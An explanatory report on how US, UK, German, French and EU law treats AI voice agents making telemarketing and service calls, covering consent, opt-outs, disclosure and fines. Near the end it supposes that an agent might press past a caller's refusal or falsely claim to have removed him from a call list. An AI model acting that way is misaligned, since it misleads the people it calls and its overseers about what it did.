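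This approach might also cover companies that do not think of themselves as phone companies. The FCC says a business can be a provider regardless of its technology or the "commercial name" of its service. A vendor that sells an AI voice agent together with a number and a phone connection could plausibly qualify, and would then have to file in the database and know its customers. A vendor whose software runs on its customer's own phone account could more easily argue that it is not a provider. The FCC has not said how it would treat either kind of vendor.

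### Small companies, old networks and foreign calls

Small providers worry about the cost of these checks. WISPA, which represents wireless internet companies, raised the issue with the FCC before the customer proposal. The Cloud Communications Alliance asked the agency to let providers rely on checks that others had already done, but the FCC declined for now because it feared creating a loophole. The FCC expects the May proposal to impose minimal costs on companies that already take their duties seriously, but it gives no total and asks the industry for figures.

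Exempting small companies altogether would be risky because carriers outside the top tier gave so many invalid numbers an A. A better way to limit the burden would be to vary the checks with the number of calls a customer wants to make, an option the FCC is considering. A rural phone company whose customers are families and shops would then need to do little more than confirm their identities, while a company that sold lines to a mass-calling business would have to investigate that business.

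Providers also have a financial reason not to vet their customers carefully. Numeracle told the FCC that it did not trust originating carriers to do this vetting because they earn money from the volume of traffic. A large fine for each illegal call could outweigh that revenue for a company with assets to lose. It would matter less to a shell company that can close and reopen under another name, so the barriers to returning to the database are important.

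Signatures also work only on internet-based networks. If a call crosses older equipment, the patient's phone company may receive it unsigned even though the clinic's provider signed it correctly. A dishonest provider could choose such a route to hide where a call came from. The FCC wants to prohibit deliberately routing calls this way, and has a separate proposal on authenticating calls over older networks. Until providers replace or adapt the older equipment, blocking unsigned internet calls will leave a gap.

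Calls from abroad are harder to police because the FCC has no direct authority over most foreign phone companies. It relies on the US gateway providers that accept their traffic. Existing measures have reduced some spoofing but not stopped scams from overseas or through chains of resold numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026). A gateway provider can refuse calls from a foreign company with a bad record but may struggle to tell who owns that company. BT Americas, part of the British telecoms group, warned in 2021 that restricting foreign providers could conflict with privacy laws abroad and provoke retaliation.

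### When honest callers look like robocallers

Stricter policing will also stop some lawful calls. Convo, which provides sign-language relay calls for Deaf people, fears that its users' calls could receive a C-level attestation and that phone companies might then block them or label them as spam. Current rules protect calls to 911, and the FCC has asked whether to extend explicit protection to other services, including the 988 suicide and crisis line.

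AI voice agents face a similar risk. An industry code that the FCC cites suggests watching for short calls, low average call length and a low share of answered calls. An honest clinic's agent could easily trigger such a test. About half of the answered calls in the traffic that *FEND* examined did not reach a live person, and many of those calls would probably be brief. Software that looks only at traffic patterns may not distinguish the clinic from a scammer, so the clinic's provider needs to know who the clinic is and why it is calling.

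If a large carrier cut off a small provider because of one bad customer, it could also harm the provider's other customers, who might be unable to call anyone until they found a new provider. The May proposal would require five business days' notice to the small provider, but the FCC has only asked whether that provider should then have to warn its customers. A clinic might therefore not learn of the problem until its reminder calls stopped going through.

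The FCC would require carriers to have an "objectively reasonable" basis for cutting off service, to discourage them from using the rules against competitors. It would protect carriers that had such a basis from liability under the Communications Act and FCC rules. This protection would make carriers quicker to act, but a small provider cut off by mistake might have little hope of compensation.

Identity checks also raise concerns about privacy and access. A provider that holds copies of every customer's identity documents is an attractive target for thieves, and people who buy prepaid phones may not have the required documents. The FCC has asked how to limit these risks without cutting people off from affordable service. Limiting the strictest checks to high-volume callers would also help.

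### Calls from people who give their real names

Identity checks work best against callers who need to hide, and the insurance broker doesn't need to. The broker can supply genuine company records, state that the calls are for marketing, buy numbers properly and get an A-level caller ID attestation on each call. The calls are still illegal if the recipients have not consented, and the provider's duty to prevent illegal calls still applies. In April 2024, for example, the FCC sent a formal notice to a gateway provider, DigitalIPvoice, over recorded student-loan calls that apparently reached mobile phones without consent.

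But a provider cannot tell from the traffic whether 20,000 people agreed to be called. It could demand the broker's consent records and check a sample, but that would be slow, and the broker could forge the records. The provider could instead use software to listen to the calls, but Commissioner Simington and the consumer groups objected strongly to this when the FCC raised it in 2024. Even a recording of the broker's AI agent would not show what the recipient had signed months earlier.

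## How the United Kingdom and the European Union treat cold calls

Under British and European law, the rules for a call depend first on its purpose, whereas American robocall law depends first on the voice used. British and European cold-calling rules apply only to marketing. A clinic needs each patient's consent before its AI voice agent calls an American mobile to move an appointment. In London or Munich, the same call is a service message and needs no marketing consent, although data protection law still governs how the clinic uses patients' details. The rules are stricter for a furniture shop whose AI agent calls strangers about a sale. In Germany and France, even the shop's human staff would need consent to make those calls.

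### Machine calls and human calls

The UK and EU rules on cold calls both come from *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve. The UK implemented this one through the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR), which it kept after leaving the EU.

Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive sets different rules for automated and human marketing calls. A business may use "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention" only to reach people who have already consented (opt-in). For calls by human staff, each country can either require consent as well or let businesses call anyone who has not refused (opt-out).

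The directive's recitals explain why it treats automated calls more strictly than calls made by people. Automated messages are cheap and easy to send, and they burden the recipient. A person-to-person call costs the caller more, so a government may reasonably allow such calls unless the recipient opts out. By this reasoning, an AI voice agent should be treated as an automated system even if it responds well to what people say, because it is cheap to run at scale.

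The wording leads to the same answer, since nobody on the caller's side takes part in the conversation. A business could argue that its staff intervened by writing the agent's instructions, loading the list and starting the campaign, but people also did this kind of work for the recorded messages of 2002. Mixed calls are harder to classify. If a receptionist says hello and then hands over to an AI, a human has intervened at the start of the call, the moment that mattered most to the Ninth Circuit in *Howard*. A supervisor who monitors 50 AI conversations and joins one has intervened in that call, but arguably not in the other 49. No European court appears to have ruled on either arrangement, or on any conversational AI caller.

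In 2017 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have bound callers directly in every member state. The proposal defined automated calling systems partly by their transmission of sounds that are not live speech, which describes an AI agent well. It would also have required marketing callers to display either a number on which people could reach them or a prefix that identified a marketing call. The European Parliament and national governments never agreed on a final version, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The rules therefore still depend on national wording, and Britain's wording differs from the directive's in a way that could matter a great deal to AI callers.

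### What British law requires

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces PECR. Five of its regulations matter for marketing calls:

| Regulation | Calls it covers | What the caller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Calls "comprising recorded matter" made with an automated calling system | Have consent that specifically covers automated calls |
| 21 | Unsolicited marketing calls generally | Leave out people who have objected and numbers on the Telephone Preference Service |
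| 21A | Calls about claims management, such as help with seeking compensation | Have consent |
| 21B | Calls about pensions | Be a pension trustee or manager, or an authorised financial firm, and have either consent or a suitable existing client relationship |
| 24 | All marketing calls | Name the business; an automated call must also give an address or a free phone number |

The Telephone Preference Service is a free statutory register of people who don't want live marketing calls. It accepts mobile and landline numbers, and registration takes effect after 28 days. According to the ICO's *What are the rules on live direct marketing calls?*, a business does not have to check the register before calling back a customer who asked it to. Under the guidance, a business is also responsible for marketing calls that it encourages or pays someone else to make. A shop that hires a voice-agent vendor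 to run its campaign may therefore share responsibility with the vendor.

The ICO's *What are live direct marketing calls?* explains that marketing includes fundraising and political campaigning, but not genuine market research. In 2006 a tribunal upheld an order against the Scottish National Party, which had played voters a recorded message from the actor Sean Connery without their consent. A British party needs consent before it plays a recording to anyone, and there is no equivalent of the American allowance for calls to landlines.

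Regulations 21A and 21B, often described as bans, both allow some calls. The restriction on claims calls dates from September 2018, and the pensions ban took effect on 9 January 2019, as Angeloni (2018) reported in *UK government bans cold-calling on pensions*. Both apply whether the voice is human or AI-generated. In 2023 HM Treasury consulted on a much broader ban covering all consumer financial products, including insurance and cryptoassets. The minister responsible wanted the public to know that any unsolicited call selling such a product "is a scam". No such ban appears to be in force. One advantage it would have over rules about voices is that the person answering would not have to work out whether the caller was a machine.

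### Is generated speech "recorded matter"?

The ICO defines a live call as one in which "a live person is speaking", and an automated call as one made by a dialling system that "plays a recorded message". An AI voice agent fits neither definition, because no live person is speaking and the agent composes its sentences during the call rather than playing a recording.

Regulation 19 has the same difficulty. It defines an automated calling system as one that can ring a series of numbers by following stored instructions and can transmit "sounds which are not live speech". An AI agent working through a call list easily meets that definition. But the regulation applies only if the communication also includes "recorded matter", and speech generated in reply to a customer's question is not recorded in any ordinary sense. SMB's *Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for?*, an article about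 a sales agent called AIR, argues that generative voice AI may therefore fall outside the rule.

If that is right, the furniture shop's agent would still have to obey regulation 21. The ICO's *AFK Letters Co Ltd monetary penalty notice* describes that regulation as covering "unsolicited calls for the purposes of direct marketing", which does not require a human voice. The shop could not ring registered numbers or anyone who had objected, but it could ring everybody else without consent. Its AI agent would then be subject to the same rules as a human salesperson while being able to make many more calls.

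A court has several reasons to avoid that outcome. Under the directive behind PECR, the test is whether a human intervenes, and the directive doesn't mention recordings. Regulation 19 also distinguishes the systems it covers from live speech, and the ICO has committed to interpreting PECR in a way that gives people a high level of protection. Some AI calls would fall under regulation 19 in any case, because a vendor that stores its agent's opening line as an audio file to save half a second begins every call with a recording.

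On the other side, courts tend to read penalties narrowly, and the drafters wrote both "recorded matter" and "not live speech" when they could have used only the second phrase. Since Brexit, British courts have also been under less pressure to make domestic law fit a directive. The ICO would probably treat an AI sales call as automated, and a cautious business should get consent, but a company that could afford to appeal would have a respectable argument. Parliament could have removed the doubt when it revised several of PECR's definitions in 2025, but it left "recorded matter" unchanged.

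### The avatar calls

The ICO came closest to ruling on the question with fines dated 28 August 2025 against two energy firms, for calls made with what it calls "avatar" software. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), call agents abroad played scripted lines that voice actors had recorded. Recipients thought they were speaking to a local energy adviser called Jo, Helen or Ian. Mathew Terry was the director of one firm and, until March 2024, a director of the other.

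| | Home Improvement Marketing Ltd | Green Spark Energy Ltd |
|---|---|---|
| What the calls promoted | Solar panels | Loft insulation |
| Period | 31 May to 31 August 2023 | May 2023 to May 2024 |
| Automated calls | 2,449,380 | 9,587,050 |
| Complaints | 274 | 497 |
| Fine | £300,000 | £250,000 |
| Fine per call | About 12p | Less than 3p |

The ICO's *Home Improvement Marketing Ltd monetary penalty notice* (2025) shows how the business worked. Terry told telemarketing staff in Pakistan which postcodes to call, and they used a predictive dialler, which rings numbers automatically. An overseas call centre in Terry's network, 1 in 4 BPO, sold leads on interested homeowners to the company as "bites". One invoice covers a week's bites, 275 at £20 each. British staff then rang the homeowners back to book appointments.

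Several complainants had noticed something odd about the caller. One thought she recognised the woman's voice from earlier calls. Another heard "clipping" where one recording ran into the next, and a third said the software responded to people's answers but offered no way to opt out. The caller often hung up when someone mentioned the Telephone Preference Service.

The Green Spark calls were worse in one respect, because the recordings contained false health claims. One suggested that the British Lung Foundation classed fibreglass insulation as a potential hazard, which the charity's successor has denied. The people who complained included a 91-year-old man with cancer whose wife had advanced Alzheimer's disease. The ICO's order telling the company to stop, *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025), records that several people thought the calls were a scam.

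Terry admitted that "no consent was obtained". One data supplier had offered about 1.5 million records of people who were supposedly "opted in under legitimate interest". That phrase confuses opting in with legitimate interest, which is a ground for using personal data without consent. Terry told the ICO that he had not known automated calls were against the rules. Investigators found a document on his laptop titled "Introduction to PECR", which set out the consequences of a breach.

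Before the ICO fined anyone, phone companies had responded to complaints by repeatedly blocking the call centre's numbers. In May 2023, Terry told an employee that a supplier would not give a sister call centre more numbers, and the employee replied that he was "dealing with a local center". The calls continued for months, which suggests that blocking numbers achieves little when a caller can find another supplier.

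The ICO treated these calls as automated even though a human chose every clip, much as the FCC did with soundboards in 2020. Its notice does not explain why the human operators made no difference, and Home Improvement Marketing never responded to the provisional findings, so nobody contested this. The result would be less certain under the directive, because the operators did intervene. The British wording therefore fits avatar calls better than AI agents, and the reverse is true of the directive.

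Home Improvement Marketing had 28 days to appeal to a tribunal. The ICO's list of fines includes both penalties but no mention of an appeal. The money may be hard to collect, at least from Home Improvement Marketing, which stopped trading in August 2023. Terry applied to dissolve it a year later. An earlier company of his, Eco Friendly Energy, was responsible for 6.7 million automated calls before he put it into liquidation. Terry told the ICO that former employees in Pakistan and the Philippines still had access to the avatar recordings and that he could not stop others from using them.

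### Larger fines since February 2026

Until February 2026 the ICO could fine a company no more than £500,000 for breaking PECR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the limit to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, as the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026) confirms. The new limit applies to all five regulations on marketing calls. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought it into force on 5 February 2026 and keep the old limit for earlier breaches.

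The Act also changed what the ICO has to prove. Before, it had to show that a breach was serious and that the caller had acted deliberately or had failed to take reasonable steps. Under *Schedule 13 Privacy and electronic communications*, the part of the Act that rewrites these powers, any failure to comply can lead to a fine. The ICO can also fine a director personally if the director agreed to the breach or caused it through neglect. That power existed in an earlier form. For companies like Terry's, it probably matters more than the higher limit, because a director cannot escape a personal fine by liquidating the company.

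Calls that never connect can now breach PECR, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025). The older wording implied that a call had to reach someone. If a shop's AI agent dials 10,000 registered numbers and only 3,000 people pick up, the shop has broken the rule 10,000 times.

The old limit on fines was rarely the reason they were low. From 2021 to 2025, the ICO received 53,989 complaints about unsolicited marketing calls and fined 63 companies a total of £7,132,000, or about £113,000 each, according to a marketing agency's count reported in Decision Marketing's *Legitimate firms face double whammy from robo-calls*. *Cardiff firm fined for hounding OAPs with nuisance calls* (Williams, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICO fined Elderly Aids Limited £190,000, or about 25p a call, for nearly 760,000 calls that targeted elderly people, supposedly to sell them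 call-blocking devices. A large retailer with a reputation to protect and a healthy turnover now has much more to fear from the ICO, but most of the companies it catches are small.

Recipients put little legal pressure on callers. PECR lets them claim compensation for damage they have suffered, but it sets no fixed sum, and most annoying calls cause no loss that a court could measure. At the American minimum of $500 a call, Home Improvement Marketing would have owed $1.2 billion. British callers mainly face action from the regulator, the ICO, whose workload is growing. Complaints about calls with automated voices tripled in three months, according to an October report (Wise, 2026, *Complaints about 'robo calls' using automated voice triple in three months*). The ICO is investigating the calls, some of which may be meant to trick people into joining WhatsApp groups or giving away personal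 information.

### Ofcom and the phone networks

Ofcom, the communications regulator, deals with misuse of the phone network whether or not the caller is selling anything. Under the Communications Act 2003 it can fine someone up to £2 million for persistent misuse, which includes making silent and abandoned calls. An AI voice agent could make many such calls if it was slow to detect that a person had answered, or if it misidentified people as voicemail and hung up.

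Ofcom also regulates the companies that supply phone numbers. In October 2026 it fined the provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*). That is more than either avatar company had to pay. Britain has no equivalent of the American system for signing calls. Ofcom considered one but decided in 2024 not to go ahead for the time being.

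### Germany, France and Ireland

Germany requires consent for marketing calls to consumers whether a person or a machine is speaking. Section 7 of its Act Against Unfair Competition treats a marketing call to a consumer as an unacceptable nuisance unless the consumer has expressly agreed to it beforehand. A separate clause requires the same express consent for marketing by automatic calling machine. If the furniture shop persuaded a German court that its AI agent was not an automatic calling machine, the shop would still need the consumer's consent under the rule for ordinary calls.

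The distinction between human callers and calling machines does matter when the recipient is a business. A human caller may rely on a company's presumed consent, but a machine needs express consent. For example, a salesperson could plausibly assume that a hotel would be interested in beds and call it, but an AI agent would probably need the hotel's express consent first.

Since October 2021, German callers have also had to document each consumer's consent and keep the proof for five years. The Federal Network Agency, which can fine callers up to €300,000, received nearly 80,000 complaints about unlawful marketing calls in 2021 and roughly 35,000 in 2023. Both the duty to keep proof and the energy crisis of 2022 may have contributed to the fall, since the crisis left electricity and gas suppliers with few bargains to offer over the phone. Even so, the 2023 complaints suggest that some callers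 still ignore Germany's strict consent rule.

France switched from an opt-out to an opt-in system for sales calls on 11 August 2026. Before then, people who did not want these calls had to put their numbers on a register called Bloctel. Under a law of 30 June 2025, a business may ring a consumer only with prior consent, which it must be able to prove. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €375,000. Any contract that results from an unlawful call is also void, so the caller can lose the sale even if no regulator notices. The new rule has been in force for less than four months, too short a time to compare complaints before and after fairly.

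The French law makes an exception for calls about a contract that is still running. A phone company can therefore have its staff ring a customer to offer a better plan. An older rule, in France's postal and electronic communications code, requires consent for marketing by automated calling systems and has no such exception for phone calls, so the company cannot assume that its AI agent may make the same call.

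Ireland has kept an opt-out system for landlines, so businesses may ring people at home unless those people have objected or recorded a refusal in the National Directory Database. Marketing calls to mobiles need consent, and automated calls need it on both kinds of phone. An Irish shop, like a British one, would therefore benefit from having its AI agent classed as an ordinary caller, but the Irish shop would benefit only when the agent rang landlines.

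A country that requires consent for every sales call to consumers largely avoids the argument about how to classify an AI agent. But it also forbids uninvited sales calls from humans, which take real effort to make and which the directive would allow.

### The duty to say that the caller is an AI

PECR makes a caller name the business but does not make it reveal that the voice is synthetic. A British shop that had its agent claim to be human could still break consumer law on misleading practices. The EU has gone further. Article 50 of its AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, contains four duties that can apply to a phone call:

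| Duty | Who owes it | What it means on a call |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name | The agent says so by the time the conversation starts |
| Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | The provider | A signal in the audio that the listener need not hear |
| Inform people that a system is reading their emotions | The deployer, which uses the system | A notice if the agent infers anger or interest from someone's voice |
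| Disclose deepfakes | The deployer | A statement that a cloned voice is artificial |

If the furniture shop rents its agent from a vendor, the vendor owes the first duty and must design the agent to meet it. The shop would owe that duty itself if it commissioned an agent and put it into service under its own name. If a vendor's agent says "I'm an AI assistant" by default and the shop deletes the line from the script, Article 50 does not directly tell the shop to keep it. A careful vendor would make the line impossible to remove, and one that advertised an easy way to switch it off would struggle to show that it had complied.

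The duty to inform does not apply where the AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, given the circumstances. A flat robotic voice reading a menu might qualify, as might a callback that a customer booked with something labelled as an AI assistant. A fluent agent that pauses, laughs and answers questions about delivery would not qualify. As voices become more natural, the exception covers fewer calls. The Act's recitals also call for attention to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so a caller with many elderly customers should not rely on what a younger listener would notice.

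People must receive the information no later than their first interaction with the AI, so the duty also covers calls that a human starts. A receptionist can greet the person, but the person must know that an AI is involved by the time it takes over.

The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely seem authentic. A generic synthetic voice does not resemble anyone in particular, so the shop's ordinary agent is probably not a deepfake. A clone of a well-known actor's voice would be a deepfake if listeners would take it for the actor, even if the actor had licensed the voice to the shop. The shop would then have to disclose that the voice was artificial.

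The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not the duties to inform people and to disclose deepfakes. Those two duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment also delayed the duty to add machine-readable marks until 2 December for systems already on the market, so that duty now applies to them too. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the maximum is lower for smaller firms.

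These duties apply to calls into the EU from elsewhere, so a British or American shop that rings people in Lyon must meet them even if its software runs at home. Disclosure does not replace consent. An agent that says it is an AI and then tries to sell a sofa to someone who never agreed to be called complies with the AI Act but breaks French marketing law.

### One sales call in four countries

Suppose the furniture shop's AI voice agent calls a consumer's mobile phone to sell her a sofa. She has never dealt with the shop, has not agreed to any calls and is not on a do-not-call register. The agent speaks first, in a natural-sounding generic voice.

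| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the shop need her consent? | Yes, in writing | Probably, if generated speech counts as "recorded matter" | Yes, expressly | Yes |
| Could a human have made the call without it? | Yes | Yes | No | No, since 11 August 2026 |
| Must the agent name the shop? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it say that it is an AI? | No federal rule | No specific rule | Yes | Yes |
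| What could the unwanted call cost? | $500 in damages, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful or knowing | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | A fine of up to €300,000 | A fine of up to €375,000, and the sale is void |
| Who is most likely to act? | Recipients, often in a class action | The ICO | The Federal Network Agency, competitors or consumer groups | The consumer protection authority |

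## What consent a call needs and how people withdraw it

An American business may use an AI voice agent to call strangers' mobile phones if each of them has consented. The FCC relies on that consent to separate wanted calls from unwanted ones, and the consumer groups that want AI-specific consent rely on it even more. But people often give consent on web forms they fill in to get something else, such as a car insurance quote.

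### How a quote form becomes a phone call

A lead generator is a company that finds likely customers and sells their details. Suppose a driver looking for cheaper car insurance lands on a comparison site that a lead generator runs:

1. The site asks for his ZIP code, car and mobile number. Small print near the button says that by clicking he agrees to sales calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice from the site and its "marketing partners", whose names appear behind a link.
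2. He clicks, which can count as a signature under the FCC's rules.
3. The site sells his details to several brokers, often with a record of the page he saw and the time he clicked. A buyer may sell them on again.
4. One broker's AI voice agent rings him, perhaps within a minute.

The driver wanted quotes, so he probably expected a few calls, but he is less likely to have expected them from 50 companies, or from one that sells funeral plans. In a 2022 order about student-loan robocalls, the FCC described consent forms that linked to a second website naming 5,329 partners. It held that such a list did not show consent to calls from any one partner, but nobody has settled how long a list can be before it no longer shows consent.

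The broker also has to trust a record that someone else made. The driver may have mistyped his number, or a previous owner of the number may have filled in the form. Gryphon AI (2026), which sells compliance software to callers, reports that a Texas magistrate judge in *Mitchelmore v. AdaptHealth* ordered a company to identify every "wrong number" code across all its calling campaigns.

Good records can help an honest caller defend itself. Gryphon AI also describes *Smith v. GetMeHealthCare*, in which a woman sued over 31 sales calls to a number on the do-not-call registry. The company replied that during one call she had given her date of birth and insurance details and enrolled in a health plan. In July 2026 a Florida judge let the company countersue her for fraud. Her enrolment may undermine her story, but it does not prove that she had agreed to be called.

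### The one-to-one consent rule

In December 2023 the FCC tried to make consent more specific. Under its "one-to-one" rule, each consent to sales robocalls would have covered a single seller, and the calls would have had to relate "logically and topically" to the website where the person consented. Consent given on a car-loan site would not have covered calls about debt consolidation. The site could still have offered several brokers, but the person would have had to choose each one.

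The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a trade group, challenged the rule in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court struck down both requirements in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on 24 January 2025, three days before they were due to take effect. Congress had not defined "prior express consent", so the judges gave the phrase its ordinary legal meaning, a clear advance statement that a person is willing to receive the call. A person can consent to calls from several sellers at once, or to calls about subjects unrelated to the website. The court held that the FCC had exceeded its power to implement the Act by narrowing what counts as consent.

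The court's decision took formal effect on 30 April 2025, so a single click can again count as consent for many sellers. The FCC deleted the one-to-one wording from its rules that August, in *Delete, Delete, Delete; Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2025).

The Eleventh Circuit was probably right that a person can agree to calls from 20 brokers. The court's own definition could still help the driver argue that he did not agree, because a link he never opened is weak evidence of a clear statement. But he would have to make that argument in a lawsuit after the calls had started, whereas the one-to-one rule would have prevented many of them.

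### Does a sales call need written consent?

The FCC has required written consent for sales robocalls since October 2013, but in 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not require the consent to be written.

Radley Bradford put his mobile number on his service-plan agreement with a Texas pest-control company. The company made prerecorded calls asking him to schedule a "renewal inspection". He booked inspections and renewed the plan four times, then sued because he had never given written consent to the calls. The trial judge ruled against him, finding that the calls were not telemarketing. On 25 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against him for a broader reason in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026). It held that spoken or written consent is enough for any prerecorded call, so it didn't matter whether these were sales calls.

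Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod cited *McLaughlin*, in which the Supreme Court held that trial judges are not bound by FCC interpretations. She also consulted a 1990 law dictionary, which defined express consent as consent given directly, "either viva voce [by word of mouth] or in writing". Because Congress required only "prior express consent", the court found no basis for requiring a signature for sales calls.

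That part of the decision is persuasive. The finding that Bradford had consented is harder to reconcile with the same dictionary's definition, under which express consent needs "no inference or implication". Bradford had written down a phone number, and he apparently expected appointment reminders. The court pointed out that he had not limited the calls to reminders, had later confirmed that the company could ring his mobile, and had never objected. His lawyers raised the difference between express and implied consent too late for the court to consider it properly, but the court said the argument would have failed anyway. On this reasoning, a Texan who gives an insurer his number so that it can reach him may also have consented to sales calls from its AI voice agent.

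A federal judge in Maryland soon agreed with the Fifth Circuit. In *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com Opinion* (2026), the judge reconsidered an earlier ruling that the company had needed written consent. Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) explains that on 20 March the court held that the plaintiff's spoken consent was enough, ruled for the company and decertified the class it had previously certified. The court said that only Congress could require written consent.

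The Maryland judge also suggested that courts might need to reconsider "vicarious liability under the TCPA", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Strike Two for TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*. Vicarious liability makes a business legally responsible for calls that a contractor makes on its behalf. If courts abandoned it, a broker could buy calls from a small vendor and leave recipients to sue a company with no money. That would probably weaken the Act more than allowing spoken consent would.

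Wernick (2026), in *Current Month (February 2026)*, writes that the federal appeals courts diverge on written consent, and JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit holds written consent not required for telemarketing calls* reports that *Bradford* broke with long-standing precedent elsewhere. But most of the decisions requiring written consent are older than *Bradford*, and many of the judges who made them believed they had to follow the FCC. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have considered the Fifth Circuit's reasoning and rejected it.

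*Bradford* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. According to GALA's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*, the Fifth Circuit did not strike down the FCC's rule, which still applies where courts have not rejected it. The National Law Review adds that state telemarketing laws may be stricter. The Federal Trade Commission's rule and the do-not-call rules can still require a signed agreement. A company that calls nationwide would be unwise to stop collecting signatures.

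Spoken consent may sometimes reflect a more genuine choice than a form. If a broker's employee asks the driver, "Can our AI assistant ring you tomorrow with a price?" and he says yes, he has at least heard the question. But his consent is hard to prove if nobody recorded it. The decision also makes it harder for the FCC to require AI-specific consent, since a judge could object that Congress did not require that either.

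### How people withdraw consent

A single click can authorise calls from dozens of companies, so people rely heavily on their right to withdraw consent. In 2015 the FCC ruled that they could do so in any reasonable way. It added that principle to its rules in 2024, in *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers to Stop Robocalls*, and gave callers at most ten business days to honour a request. Under those rules, callers also "may not designate an exclusive means" of withdrawing, the National Law Review reports.

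The most disputed part of the 2024 rules was "revoke-all", under which a person who refuses one kind of robocall withdraws consent to every other kind from the same caller. Banks said they would struggle to pass a refusal from one business unit to all the others, and electric utilities said that changing their systems would take substantial money, staff and time. The FCC twice postponed the requirement. Its order of 6 January 2026 moved the date from 11 April 2026 to 31 January 2027.

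That date no longer matters because the FCC has replaced the rule. The commissioners approved the new rule 3–0 on 30 September 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*), and it took effect on 25 November.

| | 2024 rules | Since 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a person can withdraw | Any reasonable method | Any reasonable method, unless the caller announces an approved method as the only one |
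| What refusing an informational call stops | All robocalls that need consent (never took effect) | Only that category of call, if the caller chooses |
| What refusing a sales call stops | All robocalls that need consent (never took effect) | All sales robocalls and texts from that caller |
| Time limit | Ten business days | Ten business days |

A caller can now choose one or more of three approved methods for opting out: an automated voice or key-press option during the call, a reply to a text with a standard word such as "stop", or a website or phone number. The caller must clearly disclose which methods it chose on the call or in the text. If it does, it may ignore requests that people make in other ways (*FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*).

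Banks and consumer groups both wanted to end the revoke-all rule, under which a customer who stopped payment reminders could also have lost fraud alerts. In a survey that bankers submitted to the FCC, 62% of respondents were concerned about losing such messages. The question's wording probably encouraged people to say yes, but the problem was real, and no commenter opposed changing the rule.

NCLC made its support conditional on callers telling people that a refusal covered only one type of message, and offering an automated way to refuse them all. The FCC's draft order requires neither, though the FCC is asking whether to require a way to refuse everything. The draft also does not define a "category". A patient who tells the clinic's AI agent to stop its appointment reminders may therefore still get calls about bills, test results and flu jabs, and have to refuse each separately. The FCC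 considered this burden minimal. It probably is for a clinic with three kinds of call, but a bank could divide its messages into a dozen categories.

Earlier, in October 2025, the agency dropped a plan for a much larger change that would have ended people's right to tell telemarketers and robocallers to stop, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers to "stop calling"*. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had defended the automated opt-out that month as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls without a lawsuit or government help.

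### "I'm busy, don't ring me again"

The driver is at work when the broker's AI voice agent rings. It names the broker, explains how to opt out and starts talking about car insurance. He says, "I'm busy, don't ring me again," and hangs up.

**What the agent must recognise.** "I'm busy" alone would be a reason to try later, and an agent instructed to win customers might log the reply that way. But the driver also said "Don't ring me again", so the agent should treat the whole sentence as a refusal. If he had stayed on the line, it could have asked whether he wanted no more calls at all. Since he hung up, the broker should assume that he did. If that assumption is wrong, the broker loses one possible sale, whereas another call could cost it at least $500.

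A keypad menu would not have registered the request, because the driver pressed nothing. When the FCC adopted the 2024 rules, JD Supra's *FCC Adopts New TCPA Rules* criticised them because companies would have to train systems to recognise refusals in natural language. Language models already do this fairly well. They can also recognise a refusal in Spanish, or detect that a patient objects to billing calls but still wants appointment reminders.

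But a key press is hard to misunderstand, and ordinary software can act on it the same way every time. An AI agent might mishear the driver over office noise, or treat his refusal as an objection to overcome. It might also say "I've taken you off our list" without using the tool that removes him. To guard against this, a vendor could have separate software check the transcript for refusals, block the number and end the call, whatever the model says next. Keeping a key-press option would also help people whose speech the agent doesn't understand.

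Under the new rule, the broker could announce at the start of the call that pressing 9 is the only way to opt out. It could then argue that the driver's words did not withdraw his consent, even though its agent may have understood him perfectly. That argument should not help the broker much on a sales call, because telemarketers must also keep their own do-not-call lists, and the FCC's draft left that duty unchanged. However, the driver's right to sue under the do-not-call rules is weaker.

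A judge might also decide that clearly refusing aloud ends consent under the Act, even if the FCC lets callers choose a different method. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Osorio v. State Farm* in 2014 that people can withdraw consent orally unless a contract says otherwise. The Fifth Circuit was free to interpret the Act for itself when it loosened the rules on giving consent, and other courts could use the same freedom to preserve an easy way to withdraw it.

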